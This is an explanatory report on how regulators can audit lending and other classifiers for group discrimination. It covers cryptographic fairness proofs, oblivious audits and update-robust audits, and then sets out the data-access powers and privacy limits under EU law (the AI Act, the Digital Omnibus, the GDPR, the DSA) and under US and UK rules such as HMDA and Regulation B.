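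Their own system, FairZK, avoids running the classifier on anyone's record. It calculates an upper limit on the gap from the model's parameters and two facts about each input $i$: the difference between the two groups' averages, $\delta_i$, and the furthest that anyone lies from their own group's average, $\Delta_i$. For logistic regression, which adds up the inputs with weights $w_i$ and converts the total into a probability, the limit is

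$$\text{gap}\le \tfrac14\Big|\sum_i w_i\delta_i\Big|+\tfrac12\sum_i |w_i|\,\Delta_i.$$

The "gap" here is the difference between the groups' average probabilities, which can differ from the gap in approvals.

Suppose the lender's model uses only income, with a weight of 1. In the model's units, the groups' average incomes differ by 0.5, and every applicant's income is within 3 of their group's average. The limit on the gap is then 0.125 + 1.5 = 1.625, or 162.5 percentage points. No gap can exceed 100 points, so this limit doesn't show that the model is fair. To lower the limit to 5 points, the lender would have to cut the weight to about 0.03, and the model would then give the richest and poorest applicants almost the same probability.

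Every model that Zhang and colleagues tested had a limit above 1. They acknowledge this and treat the limit as a score for comparing models of the same design. Lower scores went with smaller gaps, but only loosely. Two networks trained on the census data scored 57.0 and 54.8, although their parity gaps were 9.5 points and 0.7 points. The researchers suggest adjusting scores for model size or publishing reference scores from public models. Until someone shows that such scores track real gaps closely, a regulator can't use them to decide whether a lender is within a legal tolerance.

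FairZK's speed is more impressive. On a single core of a MacBook Air, it produced a proof for a network with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. The proof was 1.2 gigabytes and took 16 seconds to check.

The method also needs little personal data. The group averages and ranges might come from published census statistics, although a lender's applicants may not resemble the general population. A third party could instead calculate them from a private dataset and prove that it did so correctly. Even these figures can expose someone, because the largest distance from a group's average describes one person, such as the applicant with the highest income. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding differential privacy in future work, but that would be difficult for this figure because one very rich applicant can change it greatly, and hiding her would take a lot of noise.

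### Proofs about real customers

*OATH* (2024) presents a system that checks decisions about a company's actual customers. It works for any classifier that produces a score, as long as a method exists for proving its individual decisions. While the company serves its customers, the auditor collects cryptographic commitments to their queries and the classifier's answers. The auditor can later demand proofs about a sample of them without reading the queries.

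The sample needs to grow very little as the number of customers rises. According to Zhang and colleagues, 7,600 proofs can replace a million. If a company had given false answers to 0.1% of a million customers, 7,600 random checks would miss all of them only about once in 2,000 audits. The lender with 10,000 applicants would benefit less, because 7,600 checks would cover about three quarters of its decisions. The design also assumes that the company, its customers and the auditor don't collude.

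*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that certifies fully connected neural networks, in which every unit feeds into every unit of the next layer. Each customer gets a personal certificate that proves the decision and a minimum level of individual fairness. That level is roughly how different another applicant could be and still be sure of the same decision. The certificate helps someone who suspects that a small change in her details would have changed the result, but it doesn't measure gaps between groups.

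| Method | What it certifies | Models | Reported time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct proof | The parity gap on one audit dataset | Any whose decisions the company can prove | 40 seconds for 45,222 people and a three-layer network |
| FairZK | An upper limit on the gap, so far too loose to use as one | Logistic regression and fully connected networks | 0.5 seconds for the same network; 343 seconds for 47 million parameters |
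| *OATH* | Fairness among actual customers and on a test dataset | Any that produce a score and whose decisions the company can prove | 6 seconds for 7,600 people and the same network; an estimated 115 days for 42.5 million parameters |
| FairProof | The individual fairness of one decision | Fully connected networks | Several minutes for 130 parameters |

The figures for the two largest networks suggest that FairZK is tens of thousands of times faster than *OATH*. But when Zhang and colleagues ran both on small networks with the same underlying proof software, FairZK was only 11 to 13 times faster, so differences in proof software may explain much of the larger figure. Speed matters less for a lender than for a company with a huge model. At a millisecond per person, the lender could prove its decisions on 10,000 applicants in about 10 seconds. A direct proof would give the regulator the actual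 gap, and the lender has little reason to offer anything weaker.

### Why auditors need fresh test data

Luck and colleagues found that a certificate issued on test data the company knew in advance may not hold for new cases. They propose that the company commit to its model before the auditor draws test cases at random from the relevant population. The company then sees the cases and proves its result. The test cases must be independent of both the model and its training data, which rules out public benchmark datasets and the lender's past borrowers.

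They also work out how far such a result applies beyond the test cases. Let $t$ be the tolerated parity gap, $\delta$ a margin for sampling error and $n$ the number of people in the smaller group. The auditor passes the model if the gap in the sample is at most $t+2\delta$. A model whose true gap is above $t+4\delta$ then passes with a probability of at most

$$4e^{-2n\delta^2}.$$

With a tolerance of 5 points and a margin of 2, the auditor would accept a measured gap of up to 9 points and could rule out a true gap above 13. It would need about 10,400 people from each group to limit the chance of a wrong pass to one in 1,000. The formula allows for the worst case. The usual sampling formula would still require nearly 3,000 people per group, and the lender has only 1,000 minority applicants a year.

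This remedy makes audits more reliable but reduces privacy. The company normally sees the test cases during the audit, so the auditor can't safely reuse them for the company's next model. Each new audit therefore needs several thousand new records about real people, including their race or sex, and the company receives the details of people who may never have dealt with it. Zero-knowledge proofs hide the model from the auditor, but they don't hide the test data from the company.

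Luck and colleagues mention two ways an auditor could avoid gathering new data for every audit. The auditor could use secure computation to hide the test data from the company, or continuously check decisions about real customers, as *OATH* does. Both require more cryptography or more cooperation from the company. Synthetic records would be available in any quantity, but in tests they have tended to hide discrimination.

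A regulator could also have several lenders commit to their models and then send them all the same test cases. One batch could work for the whole group because the cases would be independent of every committed model, but every lender would see the records.

Fresh data is hardest to find for measures that depend on outcomes. An auditor can use a new loan application to help test the parity gap immediately, but has to wait, perhaps for years, to learn whether the borrower repaid before using it to test equal opportunity. By then the lender may have trained a new model on the same loan.

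### Hiding which cases the auditor checks

A company might also give an auditor different answers than it gives ordinary users. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that makes this harder by hiding from the company which cases the auditor is checking. The method doesn't require the company to prove anything about how its model works.

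1. The lender and the auditor agree on a large set of candidate cases.
2. The lender runs its classifier on all of them and commits to the answers.
3. The auditor secretly chooses a random sample of the cases and retrieves the answers to those.
4. It calculates the parity gap in the sample.

The third step uses private information retrieval, which lets someone look up an entry in a database without the owner learning which entry it was. To get the third of five answers, the auditor encrypts the numbers 0, 0, 1, 0 and 0 and sends them to the lender. The lender can't read them, but it can multiply each one by the corresponding answer and add up the results without decrypting anything, much as LinkedIn's system does with race probabilities. The auditor then decrypts the total, which is the third answer.

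This guarantees that the lender can't tailor its answers to the sample or change them later. If it wants to be confident of hiding a gap, it has to give false answers throughout the candidate set. To detect them, the auditor includes some cases whose true answers it already knows, for example from applications made through ordinary channels. If a share $f$ of the answers is false, the auditor has $k$ known cases, and each has a probability $q$ of going unrecognised by the lender, the chance of catching at least one false answer is

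$$1-(1-qf)^k.$$

With 5% of the answers false and $q=0.8$, the auditor would need 57 known cases for a 90% chance of detection.

Godinot and colleagues simulated companies that tried to hide half of their parity gap from an auditor who had 50 known cases. The table shows how often the auditor would detect this in three of the study's seven tests.

| Data and groups compared | Ordinary audit | Oblivious audit |
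|---|---|---|
| Credit card customers, by sex | 20% | 36% |
| COMPAS, by race | 68% | 90% |
| Hate speech, by language | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The improvement is smaller than it looks. The figures are for a cautious company that responds to a hidden sample by removing the whole gap from its answers instead of half. A company willing to risk failing the audit would be harder to catch. The theorem behind the figures also gives a number of false answers that is enough to pass with high probability, but it doesn't prove that a company giving fewer would fail.

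Retrieving answers takes little computation. With a 128-kilobyte table, which can hold about a million yes-or-no answers, each retrieval took roughly a millisecond and 8 kilobytes of traffic, not counting the initial set-up. At that rate, an auditor could look up 1,000 answers in about a second.

The privacy risk depends on where the candidate cases come from. One of the paper's examples uses 2,000 candidates for an audit of 400 people. If all 2,000 are the lender's own applicants, the lender learns nothing new about them. If the regulator supplies them, the lender sees five times as many people's records as it would in an ordinary audit of the same size. Godinot and colleagues considered letting the auditor submit encrypted cases directly to the model, so that no shared candidate set would be needed, but they judged this too slow for most uses.

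### Running the audit inside secure hardware

Some processors have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. The lender could load its classifier into this area, and the regulator could load its audit dataset. The processor would calculate the parity gap and sign a statement identifying the program it had run. Neither side would see the other's files, so the regulator could reuse its dataset.

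Secure hardware avoids most of the work of producing a zero-knowledge proof, but Godinot and colleagues object that both sides have to trust the manufacturer, and that the need for particular hardware limits where regulators can use it. A flaw in the chip could expose both the classifier and the audit dataset. The regulator would still need a commitment or something similar to check that the classifier in the sealed area was the one the lender used for its customers.

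### How long does a finding stay valid?

Companies often change their classifiers, and a thorough audit can take months. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, study what an auditor can say about a model that the company may replace during or after the audit. In their theory, a finding about the parity gap carries over to a new model if the new model has the same gap, however much later the company adopts it.

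The company tells the auditor what kinds of model it might switch to. In what Ajarra and Basu call a weak audit, the auditor estimates the current gap and finds one permitted model that preserves it. In a strong audit, the auditor finds all such models. Ajarra and Basu prove that a strong audit is possible whenever the company chooses from a finite list, but not for every infinite class of models.

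Suppose the lender expects to move its credit score cut-off to somewhere between 600 and 700. Each whole-number cut-off gives a different classifier, and an auditor with a suitable audit dataset could calculate the gap for all 101. If the gap stayed within a point of its current value for cut-offs from 630 to 660, the lender could move within that range without a new audit. It would need another audit before it added an input or switched to a neural network.

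An update that preserves the parity gap can still make the classifier less fair in other ways, for example by rejecting more creditworthy minority applicants and approving more minority applicants who would default. The gap can also change without an update if different people start to apply.

Commitments are stricter than this theory, because even a harmless change to a model produces a new code and requires a new certificate. If the lender updated its model every month and the auditor used fresh data each time, the audits would need 12 batches of test cases a year. If the lender could commit to all 12 versions in advance, they would need only one. By Luck and colleagues' formula, that batch would need to be about 30% larger than a batch for a single model, to allow for the extra chances of a wrong pass. But lenders usually update their models in response to new data, and they can't commit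 to a model they have not yet trained.

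## What access does European Union law give regulators, and what privacy limits does it set?

European Union law lets several authorities demand a company's records, and some will be able to demand its training data and source code. The widest powers come from the AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), but they will have little effect on lenders before December 2027. Until then, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and national equality law matter more. In July 2026 an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI delayed parts of the AI Act and let many more companies use data on ethnicity, health and similar characteristics to look for bias.

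### What market surveillance authorities can demand

The AI Act regulates AI systems much as EU law regulates toys or machines. A provider develops a system and puts its own name on it, and a deployer uses it. A lender that builds and uses its own classifier is both. The strictest rules apply to high-risk systems. According to the European Disability Forum's *A briefing explaining the AI omnibus deal*, these include systems that help decide who gets a job, a university place, a bank loan or social benefits.

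Market surveillance authorities enforce the AI Act in each country. Under Article 74 of the Act, the authority for a regulated lender is normally the national financial supervisor, though a country may choose another body. For systems used in policing, border control and the courts, the authority is the data protection authority or a body that meets the same legal conditions.

Article 74 requires providers of high-risk systems to give the authority full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data. Developers use validation data to tune a model and testing data to evaluate it. The access must be relevant and limited to what the authority needs for its tasks. The authority can inspect the data remotely, so it needn't always take a copy of past borrowers' records.

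Source code is harder to get. The authority has to make a reasoned request and show both that it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the high-risk requirements and that testing and checks based on the data and documentation have been exhausted or have proved insufficient. This order suits a discrimination audit because queries and a good audit dataset usually reveal more about a gap than code does. Article 74 doesn't say whether "source code" includes a model's learned weights. For a neural network, the code without the weights would show how the lender trained the classifier but not how the classifier reaches decisions.

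The authority also has the powers in the EU's general regulation on market surveillance, which was written for physical products. It can obtain samples under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them, and Article 74 lets it do so remotely. A supervisor could perhaps submit test applications without identifying itself, which would make it harder for a lender to treat the auditor differently from real applicants.

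The data listed in Article 74 covers the datasets used to develop the system but not the decisions about actual applicants, which are needed to measure a parity gap. To get the lender's 10,000 decisions, the supervisor would have to use its general power to demand information about whether a product complies with the law. Article 74 extends that power to deployers, which matters when a lender buys its classifier from another firm, because the seller then holds the training data and the lender holds the decisions.

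Under the AI Act procedure reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), if the authority has good reason to think that a system endangers fundamental rights, it must evaluate the system and involve the public bodies that protect those rights. A company whose system breaks the Act's rules has at most 15 working days to correct or withdraw it. After that, the authority can restrict or ban the system.

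### Confidentiality and deletion

*Article 78* of the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires everyone involved in applying the Act to keep what they learn confidential. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary to assess risk and exercise their powers. They must protect it with adequate cybersecurity and delete it once they no longer need it.

Article 78 expressly protects trade secrets and source code but doesn't list the people in the data among the interests it protects. Their main protections are the rules on necessity and deletion and the GDPR, which continues to apply. Article 78 also doesn't require authorities to replace names with codes or add noise to results. But the strict necessity rule gives a lender grounds to object if a supervisor asks for every borrower's file when a table of counts would be enough.

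### How equality bodies get information

Equality bodies, which investigate discrimination and help its victims, have a separate right under Article 77, as do other public bodies that enforce fundamental rights. Digital Austria's *Artificial Intelligence* lists data protection, consumer protection, child protection and employment among the fields these bodies cover.

The original wording, which appears in the European Commission's *Article 77*, let these bodies request and access the documentation that the Act requires for high-risk systems. They had only to inform the market surveillance authority. The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), changed the route:

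1. The equality body asks the market surveillance authority for the information it needs to do its job.
2. The authority provides it without undue delay, if necessary after getting it from the provider or deployer.
3. If the documentation isn't enough to establish whether someone has broken the law, the equality body can make a reasoned request for technical tests. The authority must organise them within a reasonable time and involve the equality body closely.

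The European Disability Forum objects that market surveillance authorities specialise in products and could delay or filter requests about discrimination. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, makes a similar complaint in *The AI Omnibus* (2026) and is especially worried about systems used by police and migration authorities.

The worry about delay is reasonable, since many countries are late in setting up the authorities that equality bodies now depend on. Countries had until August 2025 to name them. About a year later, when the Future of Privacy Forum published *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), only Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania had fully notified the Commission of their central contact points. Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain had done so provisionally.

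But the amendment doesn't affect powers that equality bodies have under other laws, including any power to question companies directly. The Dutch investigation into childcare benefits, for instance, predates the AI Act. Two EU directives from 2024 also require countries to give equality bodies effective rights to the information they need to establish discrimination. The new Article 77 widened the AI Act's own right of access in some ways, because it covers "information" as well as documentation and no longer mentions only high-risk uses. It's unclear whether "information" includes training data. If it doesn't, an equality body that wants to compare groups will have to ask for tests or rely on national law.

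### Using sensitive data to look for bias

Article 9 of the GDPR bans the use of special category data unless an exception applies. This data includes ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. A lender can therefore compare how it treats women and men under the ordinary rules for personal data, but it needs an exception to test for ethnic bias.

Article 10(5) of the original AI Act contained an exception allowing providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias. The Omnibus replaced it with a broader version in Article 4a. The Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, before Article 10(5) was due to apply on 2 August, so the original exception never took effect.

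| | Old Article 10(5) | New Article 4a |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use the data | Providers of high-risk systems | Providers and deployers of any AI system, and of AI models |
| Standard | Strictly necessary to detect and correct bias | The same |
| Safeguards | Six conditions | The same six conditions |
| Start date | 2 August 2026, if it had survived | 27 July 2026 |

For the newly included companies, the bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Article 4a states that these companies have no duty to look for such bias. Providers of high-risk systems do have that duty under another article, but it won't apply to credit systems until December 2027.

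A company has to meet all six conditions.

1. **No other data would work.** The company must be unable to detect and correct the bias effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. A lender could often show this for synthetic records, since they have hidden large gaps in tests. It would be harder to show if someone else could supply anonymous counts for each group.
2. **Technical protection.** The company must limit re-use of the data by technical means and apply state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation. As tools such as secure computation become more common, a regulator could expect large companies to use them.
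3. **Restricted access.** Only authorised people bound by confidentiality may use the data, and the company must control and document their access.
4. **No access for other parties.** The company may not transmit or transfer the data to others or let them see it.
5. **Deletion.** The company must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
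6. **Written reasons.** Its records must explain why it needed the sensitive data and why other data wouldn't do.

The fourth condition could make independent audits harder. LinkedIn's approach, in which two teams at one company compare encrypted data, would meet it more easily than Airbnb's, which involves an outside partner. The condition could also obstruct proposals for an independent body to hold the data, at least if a company had to give that body data collected under Article 4a. It also seems to conflict with Article 74, which gives market surveillance authorities full access to testing data. Article 4a doesn't settle whether "other parties" includes an authority using its legal powers. The sensible reading is that it doesn't, because otherwise a company could cite privacy to avoid inspection of the data it used to test for bias.

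If the lender deletes its applicants' ethnicity data after correcting its classifier, a supervisor who arrives a year later can read the lender's report but can't repeat the test. The lender could reduce this problem by keeping tables of counts, provided no cell is small enough to identify anyone.

### The dispute over the Omnibus

The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025 to simplify the rules. The recitals to the final text justify wider use of sensitive data on the grounds that bias can arise at any stage and in systems outside the high-risk category. Deployers may introduce bias through the way they use a system. The recitals also mention tools that score applications for public permits and licences, which could keep some groups from getting public services. They call detecting and correcting bias a substantial public interest, which is the legal ground the GDPR requires for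 this kind of exception.

The European Data Protection Board, which represents national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions, responded in a joint opinion in January 2026. They supported the effort to fix practical problems but insisted that it must not weaken fundamental rights, Mondaq reports. According to the National Law Review, they recommended that any use of sensitive data remain strictly necessary, with a clearly limited scope and robust safeguards.

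They got much of what they wanted on the first point. The Commission had proposed a standard of necessity, which Parliament and the Council raised to strict necessity (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The scope remained very broad. Parliament approved the final text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and the Council followed on 29 June.

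The European Disability Forum argues that companies will largely decide for themselves when they need sensitive data and whether they have followed the rules. It is particularly concerned about disabled people, whose data can be intimate and commercially valuable. For example, a speech recognition company might say it is collecting recordings of people with unusual speech to reduce bias, then use them to improve its product. Article 4a forbids such re-use, but the Forum doubts that anyone will check whether companies comply.

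EDRi says that makers of systems outside the high-risk category can now use sensitive data, and that authorities will find misuse harder to detect because most of the Act's requirements don't apply to these systems. It also says that AI tools now make it easier to re-identify people in pseudonymised records.

These objections are a good argument for inspections but a weaker one against Article 4a. Data protection authorities can already inspect any company that relies on it, whatever the system's risk category. Without some exception, a lender that wanted to know whether it was rejecting too many members of an ethnic minority would usually need each applicant's explicit consent, and those who agreed might not be typical of the rest. The more serious weakness is that Article 4a requires little of companies in return for the exception. A company outside the high-risk category can choose not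 to look for bias, and one that does look has no duty under Article 4a to publish the result.

### What the GDPR lets authorities inspect

Data protection authorities have the broadest power to see personal data. Article 58 of the GDPR lets them order a company to provide any information they need for their tasks, carry out data protection audits, and obtain access to all the personal data they need. They can also enter premises and inspect equipment, subject to EU and national procedural law. These powers don't depend on whether a classifier is high-risk or counts as AI.

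Data protection authorities enforce data protection law, which overlaps with discrimination law because the GDPR requires organizations to process personal data lawfully and fairly. In 2021, the Dutch data protection authority fined the country's tax authority €2.75 million for using childcare benefit applicants' nationality in ways the regulator found unlawful and discriminatory. But a difference in outcomes between groups doesn't alone prove a breach of the GDPR, and data protection officials may know little about how to justify or challenge a lending rule.

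A regulator also needs its own legal basis for handling the data. The lender can usually justify handing over its files as a legal obligation. The regulator would normally rely on a public task, which EU or national law must lay down. If the files show ethnicity or health, the regulator also needs an exception to Article 9. The most likely exception also requires a law, which must serve a substantial public interest, be proportionate and contain specific safeguards.

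Article 4a doesn't provide that exception, because it applies only to providers and deployers. Article 74 gives market surveillance authorities legal access to testing data, but it doesn't mention special category data. An equality body that wanted to match the lender's applicants with a population register to learn their descent would need permission under other EU or national law.

Estimating ethnicity from surnames and addresses probably wouldn't avoid the restrictions in Article 9 of the GDPR. In a 2022 Lithuanian case about officials' declarations of interests, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Article 9 can cover data that reveals a sensitive characteristic only indirectly, such as a partner's name that could reveal sexual orientation. An estimate made to sort applicants by ethnicity would be hard to distinguish from this.

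A regulator can reduce these legal problems most easily by receiving less data. The GDPR does not cover truly anonymous counts, so a supervisor that received only the number of applicants the lender approved and refused in each group would not be handling personal data. Someone would still need permission to sort the applicants into those groups.

### Access to large online platforms

The Digital Services Act covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so it applies to LinkedIn and Facebook but not to an ordinary lender. It offers three main routes to data.

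| Provision | Who gets access | What they can get |
|---|---|---|
| Article 40 | The Commission and the national coordinator where the platform is based; researchers whom that coordinator has vetted | Data for checking compliance, and explanations of how algorithms work; for researchers, data for studying systemic risks |
| Article 69 | Commission inspectors | Premises, records, and explanations of algorithms and data handling |
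| Article 72 | The Commission and outside experts it appoints | Databases and algorithms, with explanations |

Systemic risks include harm to the right to non-discrimination, so researchers could apply for data on whether a platform shows job advertisements less often to women. They must be independent of commercial interests, show that they can protect the data, and explain why they need it. The platform can ask for changes to the request if it doesn't have the data or if disclosure would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. Access to a platform's data helps little with ethnic discrimination when the platform has never recorded users' ethnicity.

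The route for vetted researchers opened on 29 October 2025, when detailed rules took effect. The Commission had already begun using its own powers in January 2025, when it told X to hand over internal documents about its recommendation system and preserve documents about later changes. It also requested access to some of X's technical interfaces. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data, which a separate rule in Article 40 covers. The Commission has shown that it is willing to enforce access, but neither case was an audit of discrimination between groups.

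The Omnibus also made the AI Office, part of the Commission, responsible for enforcing the AI Act against AI systems built into these platforms. The Office can inspect a company's premises, appoint outside auditors and order the company to provide access to a system. According to the regulation's recitals, however, officials may use information obtained under one of the two Acts to enforce the other only if the company agrees. This limits the spread of personal data, but it also gives a company under investigation some control over evidence against it.

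### What could an authority demand from the lender?

Suppose the lender with 10,000 applicants is in the EU, built its own classifier and appears to approve applicants from an ethnic minority 10 percentage points less often than those from the majority. The table shows what each authority could demand as of December 2026, and what changes a year later if the lender introduces a new classifier.

| Authority | December 2026 | From 2 December 2027, for a new classifier |
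|---|---|---|
| Data protection authority | All the personal data and information it needs for its tasks | The same |
| Financial supervisor | What financial and consumer law allows | Also the documentation and the training, validation and testing data; source code as a last resort |
| Equality body | What equality law allows | Also documentation through the financial supervisor, and tests if that isn't enough |

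The AI Act adds little in 2026, even though it became generally applicable on 2 August. Articles 74 and 77 are in force, but the Omnibus postponed the rules that define high-risk systems and set out what companies must document. Those rules will apply to credit, employment and similar uses from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. An equality body can already ask the supervisor for a lender's documents, but the Act won't require the lender to write them until December 2027.

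However, the lender can already use Article 4a to test itself. According to the recitals, the article applies early so that companies can prepare. The lender could ask applicants about their ethnicity, though it couldn't make them answer, and compare approval rates before the supervisor asks.

From December 2027 the lender will also have to examine its data for bias. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, a commentary on the AI Act, notes that anyone using a high-risk system to judge creditworthiness must first assess its impact on fundamental rights. A supervisor could start with that assessment and the lender's own tests, then ask for counts by group. If the gap remained unexplained, the supervisor could run test cases through the classifier. It would need past borrowers' records only to look for a fairer model. The Act doesn't prescribe this order, except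 that source code comes last, but the order fits the rule that authorities may request only what is strictly necessary.

Many lenders may avoid these demands for years. The Act won't apply to a high-risk system already in use before 2 December 2027 unless its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but private lenders have no such deadline. EDRi warns that this encourages companies to launch systems before the December 2027 cutoff. The exemption suits products with a fixed design better than credit models that lenders keep retraining. If retraining on new loans doesn't count as a significant change, a lender could launch a classifier in November 2027 and update it every month without ever having to give the supervisor access to its training data under Article 74.

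## What access do regulators in the United States and the United Kingdom have?

American mortgage regulators routinely receive each applicant's race and sex with the lender's decision, and British regulators don't. For most other decisions about people, American officials have to estimate race or rely on figures that companies publish about themselves. British regulators can demand a company's records and information about its classifier, but the records often don't include ethnicity. Since 2025 the American federal government has largely stopped looking for indirect discrimination, so it makes less use of the data it has.

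### Which American lenders report race and sex?

The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) of 1975 makes mortgage lenders report on their lending. Congress extended it in 1989 to cover the race, sex and income of every applicant, including those the lender refuses. One aim is to help identify discriminatory lending, according to the CFPB's *Disclosure of Loan-Level HMDA Data* (2018). Regulators receive a row for each application, with details such as the credit score, the ratio of debts to income and the result from any automated underwriting software. If someone who applies in person won't state their race, the lender has to record it from their appearance or surname, but online applicants can leave it blank.

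Some small lenders report less data or none. According to the CFPB, banks with assets of $59 million or less don't have to collect the data for 2026. Since 2018, many banks that make fewer than 500 mortgages a year have been allowed to leave out 26 of the 48 items.

By contrast, for car loans, credit cards and most other consumer credit, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally bars lenders from asking about race or sex. If the lender with 10,000 applicants made mortgages, a federal regulator could calculate its 10-point parity gap from the HMDA file without contacting the lender. If it made car loans, the regulator would have to obtain the applications and estimate race from surnames and addresses, which can make a gap look much smaller than it is.

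A car lender may ask applicants their race as part of a voluntary self-test, but regulators may never see the results. Under Regulation B, the results are privileged if the lender corrects any violation that the test shows is likely. The privilege is meant to encourage lenders to look for discrimination. It covers only information that lenders couldn't get from their own files, so a regulator can still demand a statistical analysis of existing applications.

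Lenders have until January 2028 to comply with a separate reporting rule for small-business loans. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Narrows Small Business Lending Data Collection Requirements*, the 2023 version would have required lenders to report information including the race of business owners. The CFPB narrowed the rule in 2026.

### How the CFPB alters the public mortgage data

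Since 1991, the public has been able to download most of the mortgage data, with one application per row. The rows contain no names, but matching them to people can be easy. Federal Reserve researchers found in 2005 that more than 90% of loan records in a year's data were unique, meaning that the lender had reported only one loan of that amount in that census tract. County property records show the same loans with the borrowers' names. In 2017 the economist Anthony Yezer used public records to identify 72% of one lender's borrowers in a tract where he considered the privacy risk relatively low.

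The CFPB therefore removes or blurs some details before it publishes the data.

| Detail | What regulators receive | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Address | Census tract |
| Dates of application and decision | Exact dates | Year only |
| Credit score and underwriting software's result | Both | Neither |
| Loan amount | Exact amount | Midpoint of a $10,000 range |
| Age | Age in years | Range, usually of ten years |
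| Debts as a share of income | Exact figure | Exact from 36% to just under 50%, otherwise mostly a range |
| Race and sex | As reported | As reported, without free-text answers on race |

Grouping loan amounts into $10,000 ranges makes individual loans much harder to single out. Suppose a lender made 40 loans in a census tract, spread evenly between $100,000 and $300,000. The public data used to round amounts to the nearest thousand, which gives about 200 possible values, so a given loan would have had an 82% chance of being the only one with its value. With $10,000 ranges, there are only 20 possible values and the chance falls to 14%. Someone who also knew a borrower's age and income could still narrow the matches down. Refused applicants are harder to find through property records, because their applications produced no mortgage to match.

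The CFPB accepted some risk of re-identification because it interprets the law as requiring a balance between borrowers' privacy and the public's ability to check lenders. Some lenders wanted it to alter the data until re-identification was only a remote possibility, or to publish only totals. Consumer groups replied that the public had had this kind of data for decades with no evidence that anyone had used it to harm borrowers. The CFPB also reasoned that a neighbour usually knows enough to recognise only a few people in the data. That limits the total harm, but those few people could still be harmed.

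Withholding credit scores makes it harder for outsiders to explain racial gaps in loan refusals. In 2021 The Markup, a news organisation, analysed the public data and reported that lenders were 80% more likely to reject black applicants than similar white ones. Industry groups objected that the analysis left out credit scores, which the public data don't contain. In 2022 the Federal Reserve economists Neil Bhutta, Aurel Hizmo and Daniel Ringo used the confidential data and found that credit scores and other recorded risks explained most of the racial difference in refusals, leaving a gap of one or two percentage points. This doesn't show that relying on credit scores is fair, but only someone with the confidential data could have measured how much of the difference credit scores explained.

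### How examiners test a lender's model

Data reported under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) show a regulator what a lender decided, but not how its model works. To find out how the model works, the regulator sends examiners. American bank examiners have unusually broad access, since they can ask for almost any of a bank's records without first showing that the bank has broken the law.

1. The examiners ask for the lender's policies, the model's documentation and a file of applications with the decisions.
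2. They check whether the inputs include a protected attribute or a close stand-in for one.
3. They take race and sex from the HMDA data or, for other loans, estimate them.
4. They use regression to see whether a gap remains between applicants with similar finances.
5. They read individual files, comparing minority applicants whom the lender narrowly refused with majority applicants whom it narrowly accepted.
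6. If the model causes a gap, they ask whether the lender looked for an equally useful model with a smaller one.

The last step needs detailed records of past borrowers. In January 2025 the CFPB reported that its examiners had used open-source software to build alternatives to some lenders' credit card models. Some of these appeared to reduce disparities while predicting about as well as the lenders' models.

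### What remains of federal enforcement

In April 2023 the CFPB, the Justice Department and two other federal agencies issued a joint statement promising to enforce discrimination law against automated systems, and more agencies joined a new version in April 2024. That policy lasted until 23 April 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to give low priority to enforcing any law insofar as it imposes liability for disparate impact. The order also told agencies to review pending cases that relied on disparate-impact liability.

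The CFPB then rewrote Regulation B and now maintains that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't cover disparate impact. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* describes this as the first time in nearly 50 years that the agency has taken that position. The proposal drew about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. Opponents have already sued, and according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, it is unclear whether courts will agree with the agency.

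According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the CFPB told Congress in spring 2026, before the new rule took effect in July, that it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement. Its examiners were instead looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, which might appear in a list of inputs or a manager's emails. A classifier that learned from old loans to penalise certain colleges or postcodes may leave no such evidence, because nobody needs to have intended the result.

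The rule didn't repeal HMDA or remove examiners' power to ask for records, so a later administration could resume the old tests. But some records might be missing by then, because Regulation B generally requires lenders to keep consumer applications for only 25 months, while the government has five years to sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

Private plaintiffs and states can still bring claims based on disparate impact. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* advises lenders to keep analysing their lending for it, because they remain liable under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws. Private plaintiffs can obtain a lender's records if their case reaches discovery, but they need some evidence to start one. States can investigate without a lawsuit, as Massachusetts did with the student lender Earnest. However, federal law reserves routine inspection of nationally chartered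 banks for federal regulators. New York could examine the bank behind the Apple Card because that bank has a state charter.

### New York City's published audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test the tools every year and to post a summary of the results. The summary gives the rate at which the tool selects people of each sex and race, and the ratio of each rate to the highest one (0.83 for the lender's minority applicants). The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.4 and continue to use the tool.

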